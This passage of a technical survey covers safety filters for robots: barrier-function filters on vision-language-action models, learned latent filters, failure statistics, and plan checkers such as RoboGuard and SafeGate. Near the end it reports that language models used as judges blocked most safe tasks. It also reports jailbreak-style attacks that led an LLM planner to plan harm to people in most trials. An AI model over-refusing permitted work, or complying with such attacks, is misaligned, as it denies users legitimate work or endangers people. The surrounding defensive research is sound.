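Engineers can combine these methods. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues call the difficulty of finding a valid h a well-known drawback of CBFs, and build on research that uses the reachability value V as the barrier. The evasive manoeuvre that Ames, Coogan and colleagues use to define h could also serve as a Simplex backup.

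A more conservative filter is sometimes the better choice. An exact reachability filter, the least conservative kind, lets the tool approach at the highest speed from which it can still stop, then brakes as hard as possible, which could spill hot oil. A barrier filter with a small α slows the robot earlier but more gently.

For the example robot, a braking backup is probably the easiest of the three to verify. A barrier filter above it could make most corrections smoothly, leaving the backup to act when the barrier filter fails.

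### Filters that learn the safe set from images

All three methods need a precise description of harm, which is easy to give for a collision but very hard for sweets spilling from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore developed latent safety filters that learn from camera images which situations lead to failure.

The method first trains a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how a command will change those numbers. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. A second network then learns an approximation of V by trial and error within the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to spill more sweets during this training. A third network learns the recovery movements.

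One test used a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run of 28 steps, the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, but the learned V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

The researchers also tested the filter on a physical arm that lifted an open bag of sweets using a deliberately poor controller. The filter reduced runs with a spill by 63.6%, but the arm still spilled sweets in about a quarter of them. Each version had only 15 runs, so these figures are rough.

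This kind of filter switches abruptly between the learned controller and the recovery movements, which can stop the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that a classifier rates nearly all states as equally safe until failure is close, so the filter cannot pick out the slightly safer of several commands. They trained a smoother version that works like a barrier filter. On a physical arm, it raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 38% to 80%.

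Because the safe set is learned, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Learned controllers failed even in a simple test by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, in which a simulated car had to avoid one obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which an exact controller always avoids a collision. The controller that learned from images failed in 10 of them, and one that learned with access to the car's true position failed in 4. So some of the failures come from approximating V, and the rest probably come from working with images. They add that even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the training data.

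The filter can make confident errors outside that data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that latent filters can miss unfamiliar failures and even known ones, because they overestimate safety in situations the world model has not seen. One remedy is to train several prediction networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

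Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that this warning can fail. Their simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions were all wrong but still agreed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image. The larger the error, the wider the range of possible states their filter considers, and it acts as if the worst one were true.

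Their method also helped with delayed images. In tests on recordings from a physical arm, with images 10 steps (about two thirds of a second) old, it prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. Each check took about 40 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds between commands. Cao and Bansal say their filter gives no formal safety guarantee.

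A filter can also fail because the compression discards the dangerous object. Mootz and colleagues built a simulated maze in which a ball had to avoid a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same command was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The block was visible in the images, but a filter that used the world model's latent state could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only to recognise danger, made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

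Some latent filters offer a statistical bound instead of a guarantee. Engineers test the filter on dangerous commands left out of its training and set its threshold so that it accepts only a small share of them, such as 2%. The bound holds only if the dangerous commands in real use resemble those in the test. Even then, at a 2% rate, a robot that receives 50 dangerous commands would carry out one of them on average.

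An average can also hide a particular danger. In the maze, both filters accepted about 2% of all dangerous commands. But the filter that could not distinguish the block's positions accepted 15% of the commands that the block made dangerous, compared with 3% for the filter with its own encoder. The first filter also refused 30% of safe commands, almost twice as many as the second. These results come from one simulated environment and one world model, so the percentages may differ on other robots.

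The learned safe set is also hard to change. Tabbara and colleagues note that a new safety requirement usually means redesigning or retraining the filter. They trained a single filter that takes the requirement as a sentence. It reduced violations but transferred only partly to requirements not included in its training.

### What the word "guarantee" assumes

Classical filters come with mathematical proofs, but these proofs rest on assumptions that a real robot can violate.

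The filter's model of the robot has to be correct. Suppose the filter uses h = d − v²/(2a) with a = 4 m/s², and a heavy load halves the arm's maximum deceleration. At 1.0 m/s the filter leaves only 0.125 m for stopping, but the loaded arm needs 0.25 m and hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. Wilkinson and colleagues state a related condition for their guarantee, that the low-level controller has to follow the commanded joint speeds closely enough.

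The proof is still useful when there are small errors. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a robot under disturbances can still stay within a somewhat larger version of the safe set. A designer who knows how large the disturbances can get can compensate by moving the boundary further from the obstacle.

The filter also depends on accurate sensors. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee that the arm will avoid obstacles holds only if the perception system never underestimates the obstacles' size. If a depth camera misses a glass door, the calculation of h leaves it out and the filter lets the arm drive into the door. An attacker who can falsify the distance measurements could cause the same collision without changing the filter.

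A permitted command also has to exist at every step, which is difficult when people move. If a person walks towards the example robot at speed w, the condition becomes:

v ≤ αd − w

With α = 2 and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the tool can still move forwards at 0.4 m/s when the person is 1.0 m away. At 0.5 m it must retreat at 0.6 m/s, and at 0.2 m it must retreat at 1.2 m/s, which is more than its top speed, so the quadratic program has no solution. The program may fail sooner if there is a wall behind the arm or a second person on the other side.

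The system then needs a fallback, such as a protective stop. No filter can guarantee that a robot will never touch a person who walks into it.

Finally, a filter prevents only the harms that its safe set rules out. If h measures only the distance to obstacles, the filter still lets the robot deliver drain cleaner. Designers can add conditions for particular hazards, such as a limit on how far a pan may tilt, but only for quantities the system can measure. Harm that builds up over several actions, such as the blocked fire exit, is easier to prevent with a shield, a filter that software builds from rules written in formal logic.

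## Safety filters on vision-language-action models: what the experiments found

A barrier filter requires the distance to each obstacle, but a VLA works from camera images and outputs only movements. Engineers who put a filter behind a VLA therefore have to add a system that locates the obstacles. Several research groups have built such systems since late 2025 and counted the collisions that remained. Their filters prevented most collisions, though rarely all, and the corrections often kept the robot from finishing its task.

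### How AEGIS finds and avoids an obstacle

Hu and colleagues published AEGIS in December 2025 and describe it as the first system to combine control barrier functions with VLAs. It works with an existing VLA and needs no retraining. At the start of a task, it locates an obstacle in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object that it considers the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
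2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Two depth cameras measure the distance to the surfaces inside the box, which gives a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. An optimisation program computes the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) that encloses those points.

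A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, on the side facing the obstacle, and h is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. While h is positive, the plane separates the two bodies, so they cannot touch. For each command from the VLA, a quadratic program finds the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition. This correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the VLA takes to produce its output.

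The vision-language model is too slow to run for every command, so the choice of obstacle and its ellipsoid stay fixed for the rest of the task.

Hu and colleagues set α to 10 per second and sent 20 commands a second, so the filter lets the gripper cover up to half the remaining distance to the obstacle's ellipsoid between commands. At 0.2 m/s, the gripper starts to slow only when it is 2 cm from the ellipsoid. An α of 10 per second would be too high for the example robot, whose braking limits α to 4 per second.

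### Results on SafeLIBERO

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tests for robot arms, rarely puts obstacles in the arm's way. Hu and colleagues therefore built SafeLIBERO from 16 of its tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. The researchers ran each of the 32 resulting scenarios 50 times with different object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision did not end an episode.

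The VLA was π0.5. These are the results when it controlled both the position and the rotation of the gripper:

| Task group | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (varied layouts) | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal (varied commands) | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object (varied target objects) | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
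| Long (several steps in a row) | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot more successful. Hu and colleagues explain that collisions often ruin the task, for example when an obstacle falls over and hides the target object.

On the long tasks, however, success fell by 8 percentage points. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The VLA may then behave erratically and fail to return the arm to more familiar positions. Long tasks probably give this more chances to happen.

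The averages for safety and success are calculated separately, so the 67.5% success rate includes episodes in which the robot hit the obstacle and still finished. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with an adapted version of the published code and a different model to name the obstacle. About 69% of episodes were collision-free, almost exactly the original result. But the robot completed the task without a collision in only 49.8% of all episodes, compared with 15.1% for π0.5 alone.

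Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a physical arm. They report that it avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit, but they give no counts.

### Why a theorem did not prevent every collision

About three in ten episodes with AEGIS still had a collision, despite a proof that the gripper will never touch the obstacle. The proof applies only when the system has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

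Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to violations of these assumptions. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector got an object's position wrong. In other cases, the software discarded too many points, which made the ellipsoid too small. Discarding the outermost 20% of points removes stray measurements but could also cut off the neck of a bottle.

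The proof also covers only the gripper and a single obstacle. The forearm can still knock over a glass while the gripper is well clear of it. If the example robot reaches across a desk with a laptop, a glass and a colleague's hand on it, AEGIS protects only the one that the vision-language model selects.

### Protecting the whole arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan extended the AEGIS design from one ellipsoid to five, which cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds a condition to the same quadratic program. With everything else unchanged, the extra coverage reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. The elbow and upper arm remained unprotected.

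Better information about the obstacle also helped, but the arm still collided in 14.4% of episodes when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position, so perception errors cannot explain all the collisions. One likely reason for the remaining collisions is that the filter can only estimate how the forearm will move. It corrects the gripper's motion, and a separate controller chooses the joint movements that produce it.

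The remaining collisions were also milder. SafeLIBERO counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 mm. In collisions without a filter, the obstacle typically moved about 15 cm, compared with about 3 cm when the filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm.

VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues that places points all over the arm, works without anyone naming the obstacles. It divides the workspace into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space.

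Cell size affects how long each update takes. With 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide, an update took 262 milliseconds. The researchers cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by combining 3 cm cells for the whole workspace with 1 cm cells around the task.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. Even if a robot's arm avoids an obstacle, the object in its gripper can still hit it. When the researchers left out the points around that object, the share was only 76.7%.

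Yet VLPSA did not complete more tasks safely than AEGIS. In a re-run under the same conditions, AEGIS completed the task without a collision in 54.4% of episodes and VLPSA in 52.1%, a difference within the margin of error. AEGIS had some help because the researchers gave it the correct name of the obstacle. In 39% of its episodes, VLPSA avoided a collision but failed the task, about twice the share for AEGIS. Near people, an unfinished task is usually better than a collision, but a robot that leaves two in five tasks unfinished is of limited use.

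VLPSA also needs to be told which objects the arm may touch, since it would otherwise treat the target as an obstacle. Some episodes failed because a correction pushed the VLA off course and it then reached for an object the filter would not let it touch. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated the system on a physical arm while a person repeatedly reached into the workspace, but report no success rates.

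### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so its ellipsoid is in the wrong place as soon as the obstacle moves. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter follows the obstacle with optical flow, a method that tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Every five commands, or 0.25 seconds, it shifts the ellipsoid by the distance the patches have moved. This takes about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 458 milliseconds for rerunning the object detector.

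Agarwal and Raghunathan tested six conditions, five with a moving obstacle and one with a stationary obstacle. On average, the arm collided in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. It succeeded without a collision in 29.4%, 44.9% and 50.4% of episodes, respectively, but the difference between the two filters here was not statistically significant.

Running the detector repeatedly was no better than never updating the ellipsoid. To avoid switching to the wrong object, the system ignored any new position more than 5 cm from the previous one, so it often rejected correct positions after the obstacle had moved.

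In tests on a physical arm, a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The sample is small, but the results fit the pattern in simulation.

All the moving obstacles in the simulation travelled at 5 cm/s, so they covered just over 1 cm between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm in that time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the filter could protect people.

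The filter also lacks a safe fallback. When its quadratic program has no solution, the software records the problem and carries out the VLA's original command. Agarwal and Raghunathan list a fallback as future work, but a robot that works near people would need one, such as a protective stop, from the start.

### Using the VLA's own attention

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a VLA has to work out which object to reach for. If a filter could read this from the model, it could treat everything else in the scene as an obstacle.

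VLAs contain many attention heads, small components that weight the parts of the input according to their relevance. The researchers recorded all the heads in π0.5 during four episodes and picked the one that put the most weight on the current target. For each object, their filter, KNOWS, adds up this head's weights over recent images and divides the total by the object's size in the image, so that large objects do not score higher merely because they cover more of it. The filter treats the object with the highest score as the target. If no object has a clear lead, it treats all of them as obstacles.

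Reading the model's attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds. With object tracking and the barrier calculation, the filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per command, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Averaged over the four task groups, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with KNOWS and 71% with the other filter, which was little better than the 76% with no filter. When the obstacles were stationary, KNOWS had slightly more collisions than the other filter (27% of episodes compared with 21%), but it had to detect the obstacles rather than being given their positions.

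The filter inherits the VLA's mistakes about the target. If the VLA reaches for someone's glass when the user asked for a bowl, KNOWS is likely to classify the glass as the target and permit contact. The filter protects only the gripper. The KNOWS paper describes its version of h as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

The selected head's attention could also give early warning of failure. In 80 long episodes, the researchers measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early in the task. Across all possible pairs of one successful and one failed episode, the successful episode scored higher 89% of the time. A planner could pause and ask for help when the score is low.

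### Correcting commands while the model generates them

A filter that corrects finished commands one at a time often intervenes late, and the VLA cannot adapt the rest of its movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the correction while the model is generating the commands.

π0.5 generates a batch of ten commands by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps. After each step, the new method predicts where the gripper would be after each of the ten commands. It requires every predicted distance h to be at least a tenth of the one before:

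hⱼ ≥ 0.1hⱼ₋₁

If the batch violates this condition, an optimisation program finds the smallest change that satisfies it. The VLA then continues refining the corrected batch, so it can adjust the later commands to the detour.

On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of episodes were free of collisions and 81.6% ended in success. The comparable version of AEGIS, which corrects only the gripper's position and not its rotation, reached 77.9% and 68.1%. The gain was largest on the long tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. English and colleagues conclude that repeatedly correcting actions after the VLA generates them drives it further and further from familiar situations.

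Part of the gain could come from differences in the test conditions. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. The guided robot also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues ended episodes on the shorter tasks after 300 steps, but the guided robot took 484 steps on average on one of these tasks.

The filters' results on SafeLIBERO and its variants are not a ranking, because the obstacles, time limits and definitions of a collision differed:

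| Filter | Parts it protects | Source of obstacle positions | Collisions, without and with the filter | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | Cameras, once | 83% and 31% | 50% in the independent re-run |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | Depth measurements | 77% and 9% | 52% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Cameras, then tracking | 66% and 27%, mostly moving obstacles | 50% |
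| KNOWS | Gripper | Cameras, for every command | 76% and 27%, moving obstacles | 56% |
| Guided generation | Gripper | Simulator | 81% and 17% | Not reported |

### Training a model to cope with corrections

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the VLA's training data rather than the filter. Most VLAs learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the arm along the most direct path. When a filter pushes the arm off that path, the model has no example of how to continue. Their method, InteR-VLA, therefore adds demonstrations that complete the task along different paths.

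The researchers tested two tasks on a physical arm, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and a filter built like AEGIS. Every training set contained 200 demonstrations, and each result comes from 20 runs:

| Added demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free | Safe success, π0.5 (sponge, drawer) | Safe success, GR00T N1.5 (sponge, drawer) |
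|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

With π0.5 and ordinary training data, the filter made the robot safe but almost useless. Training on the varied demonstrations restored most of its ability, although none of them included an obstacle. This makes the approach practical for a manufacturer, which can't know what objects will be on a customer's table.

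The benefit also carried over between tasks. When the researchers trained π0.5 on obstacle demonstrations for the sponge and only direct paths for the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on direct paths alone.

π0.5 still needed the filter after the new training. Without a filter, it avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

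### Hazards that depend on meaning

The filters described so far prevent contact, but a robot can also ruin a laptop by spilling water on it from a cup that never touches it. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for such cases. It first maps the scene in three dimensions and labels each object. It then gives a language model the names of the held object and each nearby object. The model outputs where the held object must not go, whether the robot should take extra care, and whether it may rotate the gripper freely. For a cup of water and a laptop, the outputs are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

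For the answer "above", the filter copies the laptop's points upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around the original points and the copy. The barrier condition then treats the inside of this shape as a solid obstacle. The filter creates no such region for a dry sponge, so the arm can carry it straight over the laptop.

For "caution", the filter multiplies α by a number between 0 and 1, so the arm has to approach more slowly. If the example robot uses α = 2 per second and halves it for water, its speed limit 30 cm from the forbidden region drops from 0.6 to 0.3 m/s.

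Brunke and colleagues found that a strict limit on rotation could leave the quadratic program without a solution, so the filter penalises tilting the cup but does not forbid it. The water may still spill if the filter cannot meet another condition without tilting the cup.

The researchers demonstrated the filter in a real kitchen with human operators and learned controllers. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the steps after the language model produces its output. If the model misses a hazard, or the map labels a laptop as a book, the filter enforces the wrong rule. The filter also checks where the held object is but not why the robot is carrying it, so stopping a malicious delivery requires a check on the robot's plan.

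### Training for safety instead of filtering

SafeVLA is the best-known attempt to build safety into the VLA itself. As Huang, Chang and colleagues describe it, the method defines safety requirements, generates many dangerous situations and trains the model on them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The usual mathematical form of such training is:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

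Here R is the reward for completing the task, C is the cost of unsafe events, d is the permitted cost, and E is the average over many runs. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.05, a model that collides once every 20 runs satisfies the condition.

Hu and colleagues object that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal, whereas a filter enforces a hard limit on every command. They also say that retraining is expensive and that safe data from real robots are hard to collect. The objection is sound in principle, but collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes with AEGIS, because its hard limit covers only the gripper and depends on obstacle information that was sometimes wrong. None of the filter studies above tested SafeVLA on the same tasks, so they don't show which method prevents more harm.

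A model trained to avoid obstacles can plan a detour from the start, while a filter only pushes the arm away when it gets close to one. But a filter can account for a new obstacle or enforce a stricter margin immediately, and a trained model may need new data.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much training on safe data can improve a VLA's safety. Its benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups: gripping objects at a safe point, interacting with people, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding hands that hold objects, and recognising dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty.

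The researchers also produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A person specified only a few key positions for each task, and a motion planner computed the rest. This took 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the arm by hand. They left the hardest level and all the dangerous instructions out of the training data to test whether a model can apply what it has learned to new situations.

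Eight VLAs were tested on the benchmark, along with two larger models for the dangerous instructions. More varied training made the robots' movements safer, but they still often failed at the tasks because they chose poor paths or misunderstood what the instruction required. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that safety learned from data deteriorates when obstacles have new positions or shapes.

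This agrees with the physical tests of InteR-VLA, where training made collisions less frequent and the filter prevented the rest. The evidence so far favours using both training and a filter.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a future filter got through all 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred during the test. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

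p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,600 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 0.19%. At that rate, a robot that performs 200 tasks a day could fail about once every three days. For the 20 clean runs behind each result in the InteR-VLA table, the bound is 14%.

Stronger claims require much longer tests. To show that a robot doing 200 tasks a day fails at most once a year, engineers would need about 219,000 runs without a failure. Even at 15 seconds each, those runs would take a physical robot 38 days of nonstop operation.

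The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. SafeLIBERO repeats each of its 32 scenarios 50 times, and Agarwal and Raghunathan point out that episodes from the same scene are correlated. In the extreme case, where all 50 runs of each scenario have the same outcome, the test contains only 32 independent results and the bound rises to 8.9%. A thousand runs would therefore be stronger evidence if each took place in a different kitchen.

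The test conditions also have to resemble real use. SafeLIBERO is probably harder than an ordinary desk, but it has no children, glass doors or spilled water. If the manufacturer replaces the VLA, moves a camera or changes α, the failure rate may change, so engineers have to measure it again.

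## Checking a plan before the robot moves

A filter on single commands cannot stop the example robot from delivering drain cleaner or blocking a fire exit box by box. A safeguard against such tasks has to examine the whole plan. This check can take longer than filtering a command, because the robot can stand still until the check is done.

### Harm that no single step contains

A task can be dangerous even if nothing in it looks dangerous. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) give the example "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". If the daughter is two years old, the coffee could scald her. The request doesn't include her age, so a system that doesn't ask has to guess. Other tasks create a danger that remains after the robot has finished. If it leaves a box at the top of a staircase, somebody may trip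 over it an hour later.

The order of the steps can matter too. Handing over a bottle is reasonable if the robot has first scanned the label to check that the bottle contains water, but scanning it afterwards is too late. Both plans contain the same steps, so a rule about individual steps cannot distinguish them.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if, then" (→):

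| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is true at every step | G ¬goto(server_room): the robot never enters the server room |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | F goto(charger): the robot goes to its charger at some point |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true | ¬hand_over U scan: no hand-over until a scan |

Suppose the example robot has the rule "Do not hand over a bottle until you have scanned its label." With h for handing over a bottle and s for scanning a label, the rule becomes:

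¬h U s

Software can convert this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that switches between a few states as it reads the plan. It starts in the state "waiting" and switches to "satisfied" if it reads a scan, or to "violated" if it reads a hand-over without an earlier scan. After either switch, it stays in the new state. A plan passes only if the automaton ends in "satisfied".

| Step | Safe plan | State | Unsafe plan | State |
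|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the shelf | Waiting | Go to the shelf | Waiting |
| 2 | Pick up the bottle | Waiting | Pick up the bottle | Waiting |
| 3 | Scan the label | Satisfied | Go to the desk | Waiting |
| 4 | Go to the desk | Satisfied | Hand over the bottle | Violated |
| 5 | Hand over the bottle | Satisfied | | |

The formula also rejects a plan to bring somebody a towel. That plan contains no scan, so the automaton ends in "waiting". The designer meant the rule to apply only to bottles and has to add this condition:

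F h → (¬h U s)

If a plan includes handing over a bottle, the revised rule requires a scan first. The towel plan now passes, and the results for the two bottle plans stay the same. The software worked correctly with both versions of the rule, but the first version would have repeatedly blocked harmless tasks.

### RoboGuard: fitting general rules to the scene

Writing formulas by hand is practical for a few fixed rules, but a robot that enters unfamiliar rooms needs rules about places and objects the designer has never seen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes such rules automatically.

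The designer lists the functions the robot can perform and gives RoboGuard a few general rules in words. The researchers used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, a separate language model receives these rules together with the robot's map, which records the places the robot can reach and the objects it has found there. The model reasons step by step and outputs formulas about particular places and objects. If the map of the example robot's workplace includes a loading bay with forklifts, the rule about hazardous areas could become:

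G ¬goto(loading_bay)

The researchers call this model the "root of trust". It never receives the user's request, so a user cannot prompt it to weaken a rule.

Conventional software then joins all the formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out unchanged. If it fails, RoboGuard is supposed to find an alternative that follows the rules and stays as close as possible to the user's wishes. But the algorithm printed in the paper discards the whole plan and returns only the safety rules, which specify what the robot must avoid but not how it could still finish the task.

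RoboGuard repeats the check as the map grows. In one test, the attacker wanted the robot to drive into a person, but the map did not yet show anyone. RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a rule blocking the collision as soon as the robot found someone.

The researchers tested seven harmful goals in simulation, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching somebody. Each kind of attack had 210 trials, using ten phrasings of each goal in three types of surroundings. The planner, which used GPT-4o, refused nearly all requests that stated the harmful goal directly. Under the most effective attack, it produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% for attackers who could see the map and the rules RoboGuard had generated. On a physical wheeled robot, the attack worked for all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard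 and for none with it.

RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit. None required the robot to carry an object or hand something to a person, so the result is weak evidence about the benign intervention rate on a robot like the one in the example.

The protection depended heavily on the trusted model's reasoning. When the researchers made the model output formulas without reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

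### SafeGate: screening the request first

RoboGuard checks a plan that already exists. SafeGate, the system by Obi and colleagues, first decides whether the planner should receive the request at all. It has six stages:

1. **Hazard analysis.** A language model examines the task, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences. It also lists missing information, such as the recipient's age.
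2. **Matching.** The system matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people, based loosely on ISO 13482. Each template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. **Decision.** Fixed rules reject the request if a severe hazard is unpreventable. If critical information is missing or no template fits, the system asks a person. Otherwise it authorises the request.
4. **Contract.** The system compiles the conditions into a contract and gives it to the planner.
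5. **Plan check.** Software steps through the finished plan and tracks where the robot, people and objects would be. It uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check the contract. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, the system rejects the request.
6. **Monitoring.** While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action. After a violation it halts the robot and blocks all further actions.

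A contract has three types of condition. If the example robot takes coffee to an adult colleague, the first type could require the cup to stay upright throughout. The second could apply only to the hand-over, requiring the robot to keep hold of the cup until the colleague has a grip on it. The third could halt the robot at once if a child comes within 1 m.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with two language models that judged requests without any additional system, and with SELP, a planner that checks its plans against temporal-logic rules. The benchmark had 230 tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and most of the others were ambiguous. "Blocked" in the table includes requests for clarification:

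| System | Unsafe tasks authorised, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

The two language models were as safe as SafeGate but would have been of little use in a workplace, because one blocked about half of the safe tasks and the other nearly nine tenths. SafeGate had no failures in the test, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. On the ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask, SafeGate asked only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, and it authorised some of the tasks it should have asked about.

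RoboGuard's result looks very different from the 2.3% its developers measured. Their tests used goals such as hitting a person, which the three general rules clearly forbid. Many tasks in the new benchmark are dangerous because of something the rules don't cover, such as an unlabelled bottle. SafeGate's developers created both the template library and the benchmark, which may favour their own system.

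The benchmark covered only the first three stages, so it measures how well SafeGate screens requests, not how well it checks plans. In a further test with 30 simulated household scenes, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorised 28. All the tasks were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. The researchers also tried the contract and the monitor on a physical robot and found them useful, but gave no counts.

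### Building a shield from the rules

SafeGate and RoboGuard need a language model to interpret each new situation. By contrast, software builds a shield from rules in formal logic before the robot starts work. The shield then blocks or replaces any action that would break those rules.

The construction works like a game between the robot and its surroundings. The software computes which situations the robot can keep safe whatever happens around it, and stores the permitted actions for each. Suppose people can still use the fire exit with two boxes in front of it, but not with three. The rule is:

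G (boxes ≤ 2)

Suppose a rule allows at most two boxes. Unlike a filter that checks single commands, the shield keeps count of the boxes. If only the robot moves boxes, the shield lets it put down two and blocks the third. If a colleague might add one, the shield lets the robot put down only one. If colleagues might add any number, no shield can enforce the rule, and the software reports this before the shield is installed.

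Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates each request into 17 bits that specify the gait, speed, turning direction and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope and nearby obstacles. One rule limits the speed on slippery ground to level 3 on a scale from 0 to 15:

G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

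At each step, the shield looks up whether the proposed command is safe in the current situation. If it isn't, a function computed in advance supplies a permitted command. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and the robot has 20 milliseconds per command.

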